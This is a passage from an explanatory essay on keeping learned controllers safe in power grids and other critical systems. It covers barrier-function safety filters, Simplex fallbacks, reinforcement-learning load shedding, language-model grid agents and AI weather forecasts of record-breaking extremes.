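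A control barrier function is a number $h(x)$ that measures how much margin the system has in state $x$. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual filter as

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

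$u_{\text{nom}}$ is the action the learned controller proposes, and $U$ is the set of actions the equipment can take. $f(x)$ describes how the system changes by itself, and $B(x)u$ describes the effect of the action. The left side of the condition is therefore the rate at which the margin changes. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

For the line, the margin is $h = 1{,}000 - F$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per minute, the flow may rise by at most a tenth of the remaining margin each minute. That is 30 MW at a flow of 700 MW, 10 MW at 900 MW and zero at the limit, so the flow can approach the limit but never cross it. This version assumes that actions take effect immediately, which is roughly true of batteries. For the power station, with its 5-minute delay, engineers would have to base the margin on the flow expected five minutes later.

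The filter also needs an action that satisfies the condition. If a storm adds 40 MW a minute and the batteries can offset only 30, the flow rises by at least 10 MW a minute whatever the filter does. Once the flow exceeds 900 MW, no action satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where such conflicts between safety and equipment limits arise in systems described by linear equations.

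### Switching back without flapping

In the line example, the monitor could return control to the learned controller as soon as the flow drops below 900 MW. If the flow then rose again, control would pass back and forth every few minutes. This flapping wears out equipment and would make events hard for operators to follow.

Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the fallback stays in charge until a separate release condition holds. That condition could be a set time, a particular state of the system or a decision by a person. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used a rule based on the margin and how fast it is changing:

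$$h(x) \ge m\,\eta\,\lvert \dot h(x) \rvert$$

Here $\eta$ is the length of a control step and $m$ is the number of steps the learned controller should be able to stay in control. In the line example, let $h$ be the distance below the 900 MW threshold, with one-minute steps and $m$ equal to 10. When the flow is falling by 20 MW a minute, the rule requires a margin of 200 MW, so the learned controller regains control at 700 MW. Damare and colleagues also required the system to stay within its operating range for those $m$ steps. This is only a rule of thumb, but a poor choice of $m$ does not endanger the system, because the monitor can always switch to the fallback again.

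A test of the whole arrangement used a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts its output in proportion to changes in power. The network brought the voltage to its target in about 70 to 80 milliseconds. The droop controller also reached the target, but took about 100 to 115 milliseconds.

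To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback on average about three control steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. They also searched for readings that would make the network take a dangerous action, and the fallback took over in time.

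This is good evidence that Simplex can work on a small grid whose equations are known. Damare and colleagues derived a separate safety proof for each of three layouts, and their equations matched the simulator's voltage to within about 0.2%. Nobody would have a proof ready for an island that forms during a blackout, or know how well the equations fitted it.

### A ladder of graceful degradation

Simplex has only two levels of control, but an operator can add levels in between, so that the system gives up functions one at a time and the essential service lasts as long as possible. For a transmission grid, the levels might look like this:

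| Level | What the learned controller may do | What triggers the step down to this level | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Take any action that passes the filter | None (normal operation) | None |
| Narrower actions | Make small changes within a tested range, without rerouting power | A safety margin gets too small, or the filter overrides the controller repeatedly | Some efficiency, such as wind power that rerouting would have saved |
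| Advice only | Recommend actions to operators | The problems persist or the grid's layout is outside the tested range, and staff have time to decide | Speed, and much of the staff's attention |
| Fixed settings | Nothing; rule-based controllers hold preset values | Key measurements are missing or contradictory, or decisions are due faster than staff can make them | Adjustment to changing conditions, so costs rise and lines carry less |
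| Local automatic protection | Nothing; relays and the defence plan act on local readings | Communication fails, or flows, voltage or frequency reach emergency limits | Coordination between regions, and supply to some customers |

The triggers in the table come mostly from measurements and from the filter, because a learned controller may give no warning when it is failing. The controller's own uncertainty estimate could also serve as a trigger, an approach researchers have tried in distribution grids.

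*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI in operations generally. When a monitored quantity crosses a hard threshold, the system restricts which actions are permitted. If breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. For a supply chain, the conservative policy is a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring stock back up to a fixed level. This rule may lead to excess stock or fail to adjust when demand changes, but a planner can predict its orders.

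Dai and colleagues put the conservative policy before human authorisation, while the table puts people before fixed settings. The better order depends on the time available. Supply chains change over hours or weeks, so a planner can let the base-stock rule run while deciding what to do. On a grid, advising staff keeps more of the service going than fixed settings do, but if staff have only two minutes, the system should skip the advice level and go straight to fixed settings.

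### Google's data centres

Google has used a learned controller with a rule-based fallback to cool its data centres. Google began in 2016 with a system that only recommended actions. Operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked for the same savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automated version that followed.

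Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different settings would affect temperature and energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the one that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state. Operators can switch from AI control to the on-site rules at any time, and the transfer is gradual enough to avoid sudden changes. Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range at first, which reduced the possible savings. Even so, Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%.

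Savings figures in this field are not always comparable between sites, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised an earlier Google figure of 40% because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions whether public sources establish that Google's system used reinforcement learning. Either way, the system is a learned controller, because neural networks trained on the plant's data select the actions.

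*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later described the fallback in more detail. It reports on adapting the method, with the building-systems company Trane, to a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site, and the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The rule-based controller took back control if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, if it failed to produce any action, or if either company was uncomfortable with its recommendations. The fallback was latched, meaning that someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

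Managers and engineers had set 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and in some situations these conflicted so badly that the AI had no allowed action left, the same deadlock described above for shields. Luo and colleagues had to find the conflicting constraints and work with Trane to relax them. Trane's rule-based controller sometimes broke the constraints too, partly because people had set them too tight. Its rules were based on experience and basic physics, and the experiment did not depend on a formal proof that they were safe.

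Another result supports handing over in extreme conditions. The AI's advantage was largest in cool weather with light loads and smallest in hot weather with heavy loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves less room for good decisions to make a difference. If this also holds for grids, handing over in an emergency would sacrifice less than the AI's everyday savings imply. However, two cooling plants are weak evidence, and the AI still did better than the rules under heavy loads.

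Neither account reports how often the fallback took over or how it performed in an emergency. A cooling plant is also an easier case than a grid in a storm, because when the AI hands over, the pipes, pumps and chillers are usually still the ones the rules were written for.

### When the fallback's assumptions fail

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model used to prove them. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the fallback works for every deviation up to some bound, such as any rise of up to 40 MW a minute. But the bound is usually based on past events, and an unprecedented storm may cause a larger deviation. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing,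 and communication networks. They found that all four fields lack safety guarantees for conditions the systems weren't developed for.

Rules written by engineers can also fail in unfamiliar events. The devices that tripped in Québec in 1989 were each protecting their own equipment from distorted current above their settings, and together they brought down the grid. A fixed "safe" default can have the same weakness. A mobile network might keep every radio channel on, which preserves coverage on a normal day but drains the backup batteries faster in a blackout.

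*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback both run correctly in every control cycle. Both need power and accurate measurements. If the meter on the example line froze at 850 MW, the monitor would never switch, however high the flow went.

Supporters can accept all of this and reply that engineers can analyse beforehand how simple controllers fail. With the limit at 1,000 MW, the line's fallback depends on four numbers: the switching threshold, the rate of rise, the delay and the removal rate. An engineer can calculate which combinations cause an overload and how large it will be, then have the monitor check whether the actual numbers still match those used in the calculation. Nobody can do the same by reading the nearly 200,000 parameters of Damare and colleagues' neural network.

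Control barrier functions allow a similar calculation. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a system subject to disturbances can still stay within a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. In the line example with $\alpha = 0.1$, an unexpected extra rise of 5 MW a minute would take the flow to at most 1,050 MW, provided the batteries can still carry out the filter's commands. The operator can decide in advance whether the line could survive that flow. Analysis also helps after a failure. Hydro-Québec raised the trip settings of its protective equipment after 1989, a far more direct repair than retraining a network, which might not improve its behaviour.

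The reply is convincing for a single controller but less so for a whole grid, where thousands of simple devices affect one another. Spain and Portugal had defence plans built from simple rules, and these did not stop the blackout of April 2025.

Knowing when a fallback will fail also doesn't provide a better one. If the flow on the example line rises by 50 MW a minute, the calculation shows that the power station cannot keep up, and the next step is to cut off customers. A learned controller that could use batteries and reroute power at the same time might have kept those customers supplied, but the monitor would already have switched it off.

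## The view that AI should stay in control through the emergency

Supporters of a third view would have left the learned controller running in that last example, because they think the grid most needs its help when conditions are worst. Even if a learned controller does badly in an unfamiliar emergency, people and fixed rules may do worse. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* that today's emergency controls depend either on operators, who respond slowly, or on preset rules, which work poorly when conditions change.

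Emergencies are also getting faster. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics instead of spinning generators, so a grid that relies on them has less stored rotational energy to slow a fall in frequency. According to Shamseldein, frequency changes that used to take seconds now take hundreds of milliseconds. In the earlier example of a 1.5 GW loss on a 30 GW grid, reducing $H$ from 4 seconds to 1 would bring frequency down to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds instead of a little over three. No operator can act that quickly, or within the few seconds it took the Iberian blackout to spread.

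But relays can act that fast too, so speed is an argument for automation of any kind. The case for learned control also depends on fixed rules working badly, and some evidence suggests they do. As frequency falls, the defence plan's relays disconnect preset shares of the load. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) explains that engineers in North America design these schemes for a gap of up to 25% between load and generation, and that local generation has made the load behind each relay more erratic. In places with a lot of rooftop solar, such as Vermont, some local circuits send power back to the grid. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) points out that a relay that trips one of these circuits disconnects generation and worsens the shortage.

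But both papers propose to fix the rules with conventional optimisation, so the flaws in today's relays don't show that a grid needs learned control. The case for a learned controller has to come from tests.

### How learned load shedding works

Researchers have tested learned emergency control most thoroughly on the slow voltage recovery that follows some short circuits. Relays quickly disconnect the fault, but by then the dip in voltage has stalled the motors of many air conditioners. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the stalled motors then hold voltage down for several seconds. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover. The relays that usually do this act whenever the local voltage falls below a threshold, without coordinating between substations, so they often disconnect more customers than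 necessary.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained an early learned alternative on a simulated grid with 39 connection points. At each step the controller received the voltage at four points and the share of load still connected at three of them. It could then disconnect up to 20% of the original load at each of those three. The standard it had to meet requires voltage to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The reward at each step was

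$$r(t) = c_1\sum_i \min\{V_i(t)-V_{\text{req}}(t),\,0\} \;-\; c_2\sum_j \Delta P_j(t) \;-\; c_3\,u(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage at point $i$ as a fraction of normal, $V_{\text{req}}$ is the level required at that moment, and $\Delta P_j$ is the load disconnected at point $j$. The last term penalises attempts to disconnect load that is already disconnected. If any voltage was still below 95% four seconds after the fault cleared, the reward was −1,000 instead.

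The weights, which engineers choose long before the emergency, determine how readily the controller cuts people off. Suppose the weight on low voltage, $c_1$, is 100 and the weight on disconnected load, $c_2$, is 10. If three points are at 0.85 when the standard requires 0.90, the penalty for low voltage is 15 per step. Disconnecting half a unit of load adds a one-time penalty of 5, so it lowers the total penalty if it restores voltage even one step sooner. If $c_2$ were 100, it would have to restore voltage at least four steps sooner.

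Vu and colleagues trained the neural network by nudging its parameters in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulating faults with both versions, and moving the parameters towards whichever scored better. They repeated this many times with nine scenarios, which combined three fault locations with durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. The three scenarios with a duration of zero had no fault, so the controller trained on six faults.

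The first version failed to bring three of the four voltages back to 90% in time, even after a fault from its training set. A second version had an extra safety term in its reward, and the weight of that term doubled after every training round with a violation and halved after every round without one. It met the standard, including after a fault at a location outside the training set. But that fault was only mildly unfamiliar, because it struck one of the three points where the controller could shed load and lasted 0.15 seconds, as some of the training faults did.

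### Texas and after

Huang and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested the idea on a far larger scale. Their synthetic Texas grid had more than 3,000 connection points. Every tenth of a second, the controller received 726 measurements and could shed load at 258 points around Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio. It trained on 14,000 combinations of fault location and operating conditions, which took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores. Later in training, the researchers gave it extra practice on the cases it had handled badly.

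In 56,000 new combinations, the learned controller shed 26% less load on average than conventional undervoltage relays. After one fault near Dallas, the controller disconnected about 1,300 MW and voltage recovered as required, whereas the relays disconnected more than 1,750 MW and voltage still didn't reach the required level.

The controller beat the relays in 99.7% of the training scenarios, according to the paper's detailed results, but the abstract attributes that figure to the test scenarios. Among the 37,038 new scenarios that required load shedding, the controller did better in 94.1%, or all but roughly 2,170. All the scenarios came from the same two summer months and used a single model of how the equipment behaves. This is strong evidence that a learned controller can handle new faults on a familiar grid, but we can learn little from it about a storm that changes how transformers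 work.

PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the final report of the project behind this work, describes a further test using models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western US. Compared with current industrial practice, the AI controller cut response time by about 20% and disconnected 70% less generation.

More recent studies have extended the method to other kinds of emergency, mostly on small grids. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) presents a controller that sheds load and adjusts power stations on the 39-point grid, where normal frequency is 60 Hz. It kept frequency above 59.58 Hz and brought it back to 59.91 Hz within 40 seconds, while shedding much less load than an earlier learned controller. It also worked with new fault locations and with communication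 delays of up to 0.8 seconds. But the researchers varied the load only between 90% and 110% of its usual level.

*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) tested controllers that damp the swings of generators against one another after a fault. The researchers left three of eight faults out of training, and the grid settled within 7 to 12 seconds after each of those three. After one of the three, a comparison controller let the swings grow and had not stabilised the grid after 100 seconds.

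The choice of which customers to disconnect can determine whether a grid stays stable. On a grid with 14 connection points, *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) found that only 23% of the possible disconnections left the grid stable. Of the disconnections that the learned model classified as safe, 95% left the grid stable, which is far better than choosing at random, but the other 5% would have left it unstable.

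### Training against an opponent

In all these studies, an unseen event means something like a new fault location or a slightly different load. Researchers prepare controllers for greater surprises in three main ways, one of which is to train them against an opponent.

Wei, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural networks together: an attacker that looked for the most damaging outages and a defender that learned to keep the grid within its limits despite them. When one, two or three elements failed on grids with 30 and 118 connection points, the defender left less demand unmet than conventional methods and other learned controllers did.

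Training against an opponent is useful because there are too many combinations of failures to practise them all. A grid with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible pairs of outages and 15,180 sets of three. Random training would mostly cover harmless combinations, while an opponent concentrates on the worst. The method therefore covers new combinations of familiar failures, such as three lines that have never failed together.

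Training against a simulated attacker does not cover failures that the attacker cannot cause. If the attacker can only disconnect equipment, the defender gets no practice with frozen meters or saturated transformers. The defender may also learn the attacker's patterns instead of a general defence. The benchmark controller that kept a line out of service to stop simulated attacks was designed to exploit such a pattern, and a learned controller could find the same loophole by trial and error.

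### Randomising the simulator

Another approach is to vary the simulator so that the controller has to learn a rule that works across many versions of the grid. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) varied the loads on a grid with nine connection points. In each training episode, every load followed its own random path of 20 changes, most small, with at most one large jump. Engineers can vary line ratings, delays and measurement errors in the same way.

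Training on varied values prepares a controller for quantities that engineers don't know exactly but can put a range on. If a power station might take from 3 to 8 minutes to respond, the controller can practise with delays across that range. The ranges are still guesses, however. The 2026 study used hand-picked ranges because real load patterns were not available.

It also drew each load's path independently. If each of three loads had a 10% chance of a large jump in an episode, all three would jump in only one episode in a thousand. In a cold snap they would probably all jump together. Engineers could add linked changes like this, but only the ones they think of. In the −15 °C example, randomising the temperature would not have helped a model whose simulator had no backup heaters.

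### Adapting during the event

A controller can also adjust to new conditions as it meets them. Researchers train it on many versions of a task so that it can adapt from a few new measurements. Huang and colleagues' controller updates a small set of numbers that summarise the current state of the grid, which takes far less data than retraining the whole network. *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (2026) pursues the same goal for frequency control in microgrids.

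Unlike the other two methods, adaptation can respond to a change that nobody anticipated, provided the change lasts and shows up in the measurements. But the controller makes its early mistakes on the real grid. *Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) shows such mistakes in a controller trained on 100,000 records from a year of a real grid's operation. When generators started or stopped suddenly, or load jumped, the power station responsible for balancing the grid exceeded its limits while the controller was adapting. The controller then found a workable solution, but on a real grid the station might have tripped first.

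Supporters can reply that a controller doesn't need to experiment, because it can use measurements to estimate what has changed and adjust its actions within limits that engineers set in advance. This is much safer than trial and error, which Shamseldein calls an unacceptable risk for critical infrastructure, but it still takes time. A controller that acts every tenth of a second gets only three new sets of measurements before the first deadline in the voltage standard, though it would get thousands in a solar storm that lasts all night. If the meters are faulty, the controller will adapt to conditions that don't exist.

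### Language models as grid agents

The controllers described so far each do one job. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also work as agents that choose and run engineering software and use the results to decide what to do next. Supporters hope such an agent could use the physical models that engineers already trust to reason about an event that no specialised controller has been trained for.

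Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a strict division of labour in which the language model plans and explains, trusted software does every calculation, and a separate check determines whether a result can go to the operator. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a similar system. One agent proposes a plan, a second runs it on a simulated copy of the grid, and a third checks whether it fixed the problem without causing another. If the plan made things worse, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and tries again.

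Grid-Agent was tested with six models from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families. Four fixed every test case on grids with up to 69 connection points, while the two smallest fixed 63% and 44%. Rojas and colleagues' agent, which used the even older GPT-4o, fixed 17 of 39 cases. These results show how the designs work, but they are a poor guide to how well current models would perform.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on cases in which power-flow software could find no workable state because the grid lacked reactive power. On a real grid, that shortage can lead to a voltage collapse. The models had at most ten steps to adjust generator voltages, transformer settings and devices that supply or absorb reactive power. They could test each step on an isolated copy of the grid before taking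 it.

An agent needs to know whether a step helped even if the grid still has no workable state. The benchmark therefore reduces all loads in the simulation until the software finds a solution, and calculates

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\lambda^*} - 1$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the highest share of the load at which it does. If the grid works at 80% of its load, $\sigma$ is 0.25. If it works at 90% after an adjustment, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.11, so the adjustment helped.

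Agents with these tools generally solved more cases than chatbots that had to list all their steps in advance. Splitting the work among three agents raised the cost without consistently improving the results. Each combination of model, design and case ran only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The cases were also easier than a real emergency, because Mansutti and colleagues kept only those they knew to be solvable within ten steps.

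In other recent tests, models also had high success rates on engineering studies. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rank ten short circuits by severity, simulate the worst three and propose countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 nine each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seven. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, completed none. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best agents can do now.

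Checking an AI's proposed actions in simulation prevents many mistakes, especially with weaker models. In *FLARE* (2026), small open models proposed ways to restore power on local circuits, and an automatic guard rejected 15,706 proposals, 15,142 of which would have been unsafe.

But a check cannot catch a danger the agent never tests for. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for a conclusion that a dangerous situation is secure when no valid calculation supports it. Its agents could check only 80 of 1,035 possible double outages, so they had to choose well. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four models did well overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the fewest steps, overlooked a critical line failure.

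Being able to undo an action also helps less on a real grid than on a copy, because reopening a switch does not reverse a collapse that has already spread.

Agents are too slow for the first seconds of an emergency. In RestoreBench, comparing up to twelve possible adjustments takes about half a minute, but some collapses leave enough time for that. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a grid that seems to settle after a disturbance. Transformer adjustments, which can backfire near a voltage collapse, then draw more and more reactive power from a generator, and almost five minutes later the voltage collapses. An agent could prevent this if its software simulated the transformer's adjustments, but a calculation that held the transformer fixed could show the grid working normally.

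### What the simulator leaves out

That example points to a weakness of nearly every method in this section. The controllers learn in simulators and the agents check their actions in them, so both can make mistakes when a simulator leaves out some of the physics.

The nine-point grid with randomised loads has such a gap. It treats loads as constant admittances, so the power they draw falls with the square of the voltage. At 90% of normal voltage, they draw 81% of their usual power, and this drop partly relieves the grid. Stalled motors, by contrast, draw more current and pull the voltage down further. Grid2Op's five-minute steps would miss most of a collapse like the one just described. Mylonas and colleagues' first test grid has no voltage limits at all.

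The reward can also have gaps. Vu and colleagues' formula penalises low voltage but applies no penalty when a point on the grid is at 120% of normal voltage. In a blackout that spreads through excess voltage, as in Spain and Portugal, the formula would not penalise the controller for doing nothing, and shedding load would usually raise the voltage further.

Supporters can reply that engineers know about these gaps and can close them. Huang and colleagues, for example, added detailed motor loads to their Texas grid. Engineers also use simulations to set fixed relays, so the relays can inherit the same errors. A learned controller is still more exposed to those errors, because training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that work only because of a mistake in it. Tuning a relay with one threshold leaves little room for this.

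Supporters also cannot guarantee that a learned controller will act safely. Huang and colleagues accept that some extreme cases will always be very hard for it to cover, so they keep the conventional relays as a backup with a longer delay. The training simulation included the relays, so the controller could learn to work alongside them. The learned controller keeps acting even when conditions look unfamiliar, and the relays step in only if voltage stays low. In Simplex, by contrast, a monitor takes control away in unfamiliar conditions.

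This compromise keeps most of the benefit of learned control, but when the controller fails, the relays respond later than they do today. They also protect only against shedding too little load, because they cannot reconnect customers whom the controller has cut off by mistake. A cap on how much load the controller may shed would limit the size of such mistakes, but in a large enough emergency it would also stop the controller from shedding as much as the grid needs.

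## Do learned forecasts fail in record-breaking events?

An operator, a fallback controller and a learned controller will all go wrong if they rely on the same bad forecast. In the hypothetical −15 °C example, both models' forecasts were far too low because their data included no night that cold. Researchers have now compared real learned forecasts with physics-based ones on hundreds of thousands of broken weather records, and their results appear to conflict.

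Forecasts of electricity demand, wind power and solar power depend on weather forecasts. A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over 6 to 24 hours, and forecasts further ahead by making repeated predictions of that length, each starting from the last. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

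AI weather models outperform physics-based ones on ordinary measures. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 papers, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI model, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But such measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test, so a model can score well while forecasting the rarest days badly.

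### Withholding the strongest storms

The most direct way to test whether a model can forecast an unfamiliar type of event is to remove events of that type from its training data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. The second version could not forecast Category 5 storms properly. Both versions had the same design and training objective, so the missing storms must account for the difference.

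When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones in other basins. The group's later paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned from similar storms elsewhere.

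That explanation is plausible but less well supported than the cyclone result, because it concerns a single storm and the researchers did not control the models' training data. Still, it suggests that conditions that break a local record may be familiar to a model trained on global data. A demand model trained on one town's records lacks this advantage unless engineers add data from colder towns.

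### A year of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each grid cell, with cells about 28 km wide at the equator. In 2020, 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land went beyond these values. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

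Over all days, GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. In record-breaking events, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

The AI forecasts were usually too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. For a grid operator, this would mean that forecasts underestimate how extreme the temperature will be by the most on the worst days. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so checking one against another would give an operator little protection.

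### Why squared-error training flattens extremes

The three AI models each give a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error. If $s$ is today's weather and $Y$ is the temperature on the day in question, the best forecast by that measure is

$$\hat y(s) = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-y)^2 \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s]$$

which is the average of all the temperatures that could follow from today's weather.

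Suppose there is an 80% chance of 35 °C on Friday and a 20% chance of 45 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. A forecast of 37 °C has an expected squared error of 16, compared with 20 for a forecast of 35 °C and 80 for 45 °C. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours 37 °C, a temperature that will not occur. This forecast gives no sign of the one-in-five chance of a record, and it will be 8 °C too low if the temperature reaches 45 °C. It is low because training rewarded the average, even though the model has all the information it needs about 45 °C days.

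HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it doesn't average in this way and can reach 45 °C. Comparing the two kinds of forecast only on record-breaking days puts the average at a further disadvantage, because even a perfect average will be too low on days chosen for being extreme. The more extreme the days, the larger the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

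Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. It should do the least harm at short lead times, when the possible futures have hardly diverged, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at those lead times.

### Ensembles and record heat

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by producing many forecasts, called members, that together show the range of possible outcomes. In the example, 10 of the 50 members might reach 45 °C, which the operator would read as a 20% chance. ECMWF has run a physics-based ensemble for decades, and AI ensembles have recently become available.

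*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The two are WeatherNext 2, which Santee Cooper is adopting for its demand forecasts, and an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The paper uses the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record was broken and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better than ECMWF's.

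The physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than all of its members had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every ECMWF member had forecast 12 hours earlier.

However, a standard statistical correction based on past errors reduced the share of records missed by ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to 9–16%. Much of the problem was therefore a consistent bias that forecasters can remove. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and both AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

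In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2021. Their score counts both missed records and false alarms, and accounts for how much a record is broken by. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

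A stricter test counted only heat that exceeded the old record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI advantage grew to 55–62%. This is weak evidence against a soft cap, because only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme and the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Fewer false alarms save an operator money, but in the 28 cases where the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than ECMWF's.

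### Which version of the past to check against

The two sides also disagree about what the weather was. ERA5 and the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its daily forecasts are both reconstructions, with different resolutions and biases. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI forecasts against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis. This common practice avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets, but it measures the two sets of errors against different standards. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison using the same standard for both. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 but larger errors against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records,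 HRES had smaller errors against both datasets.

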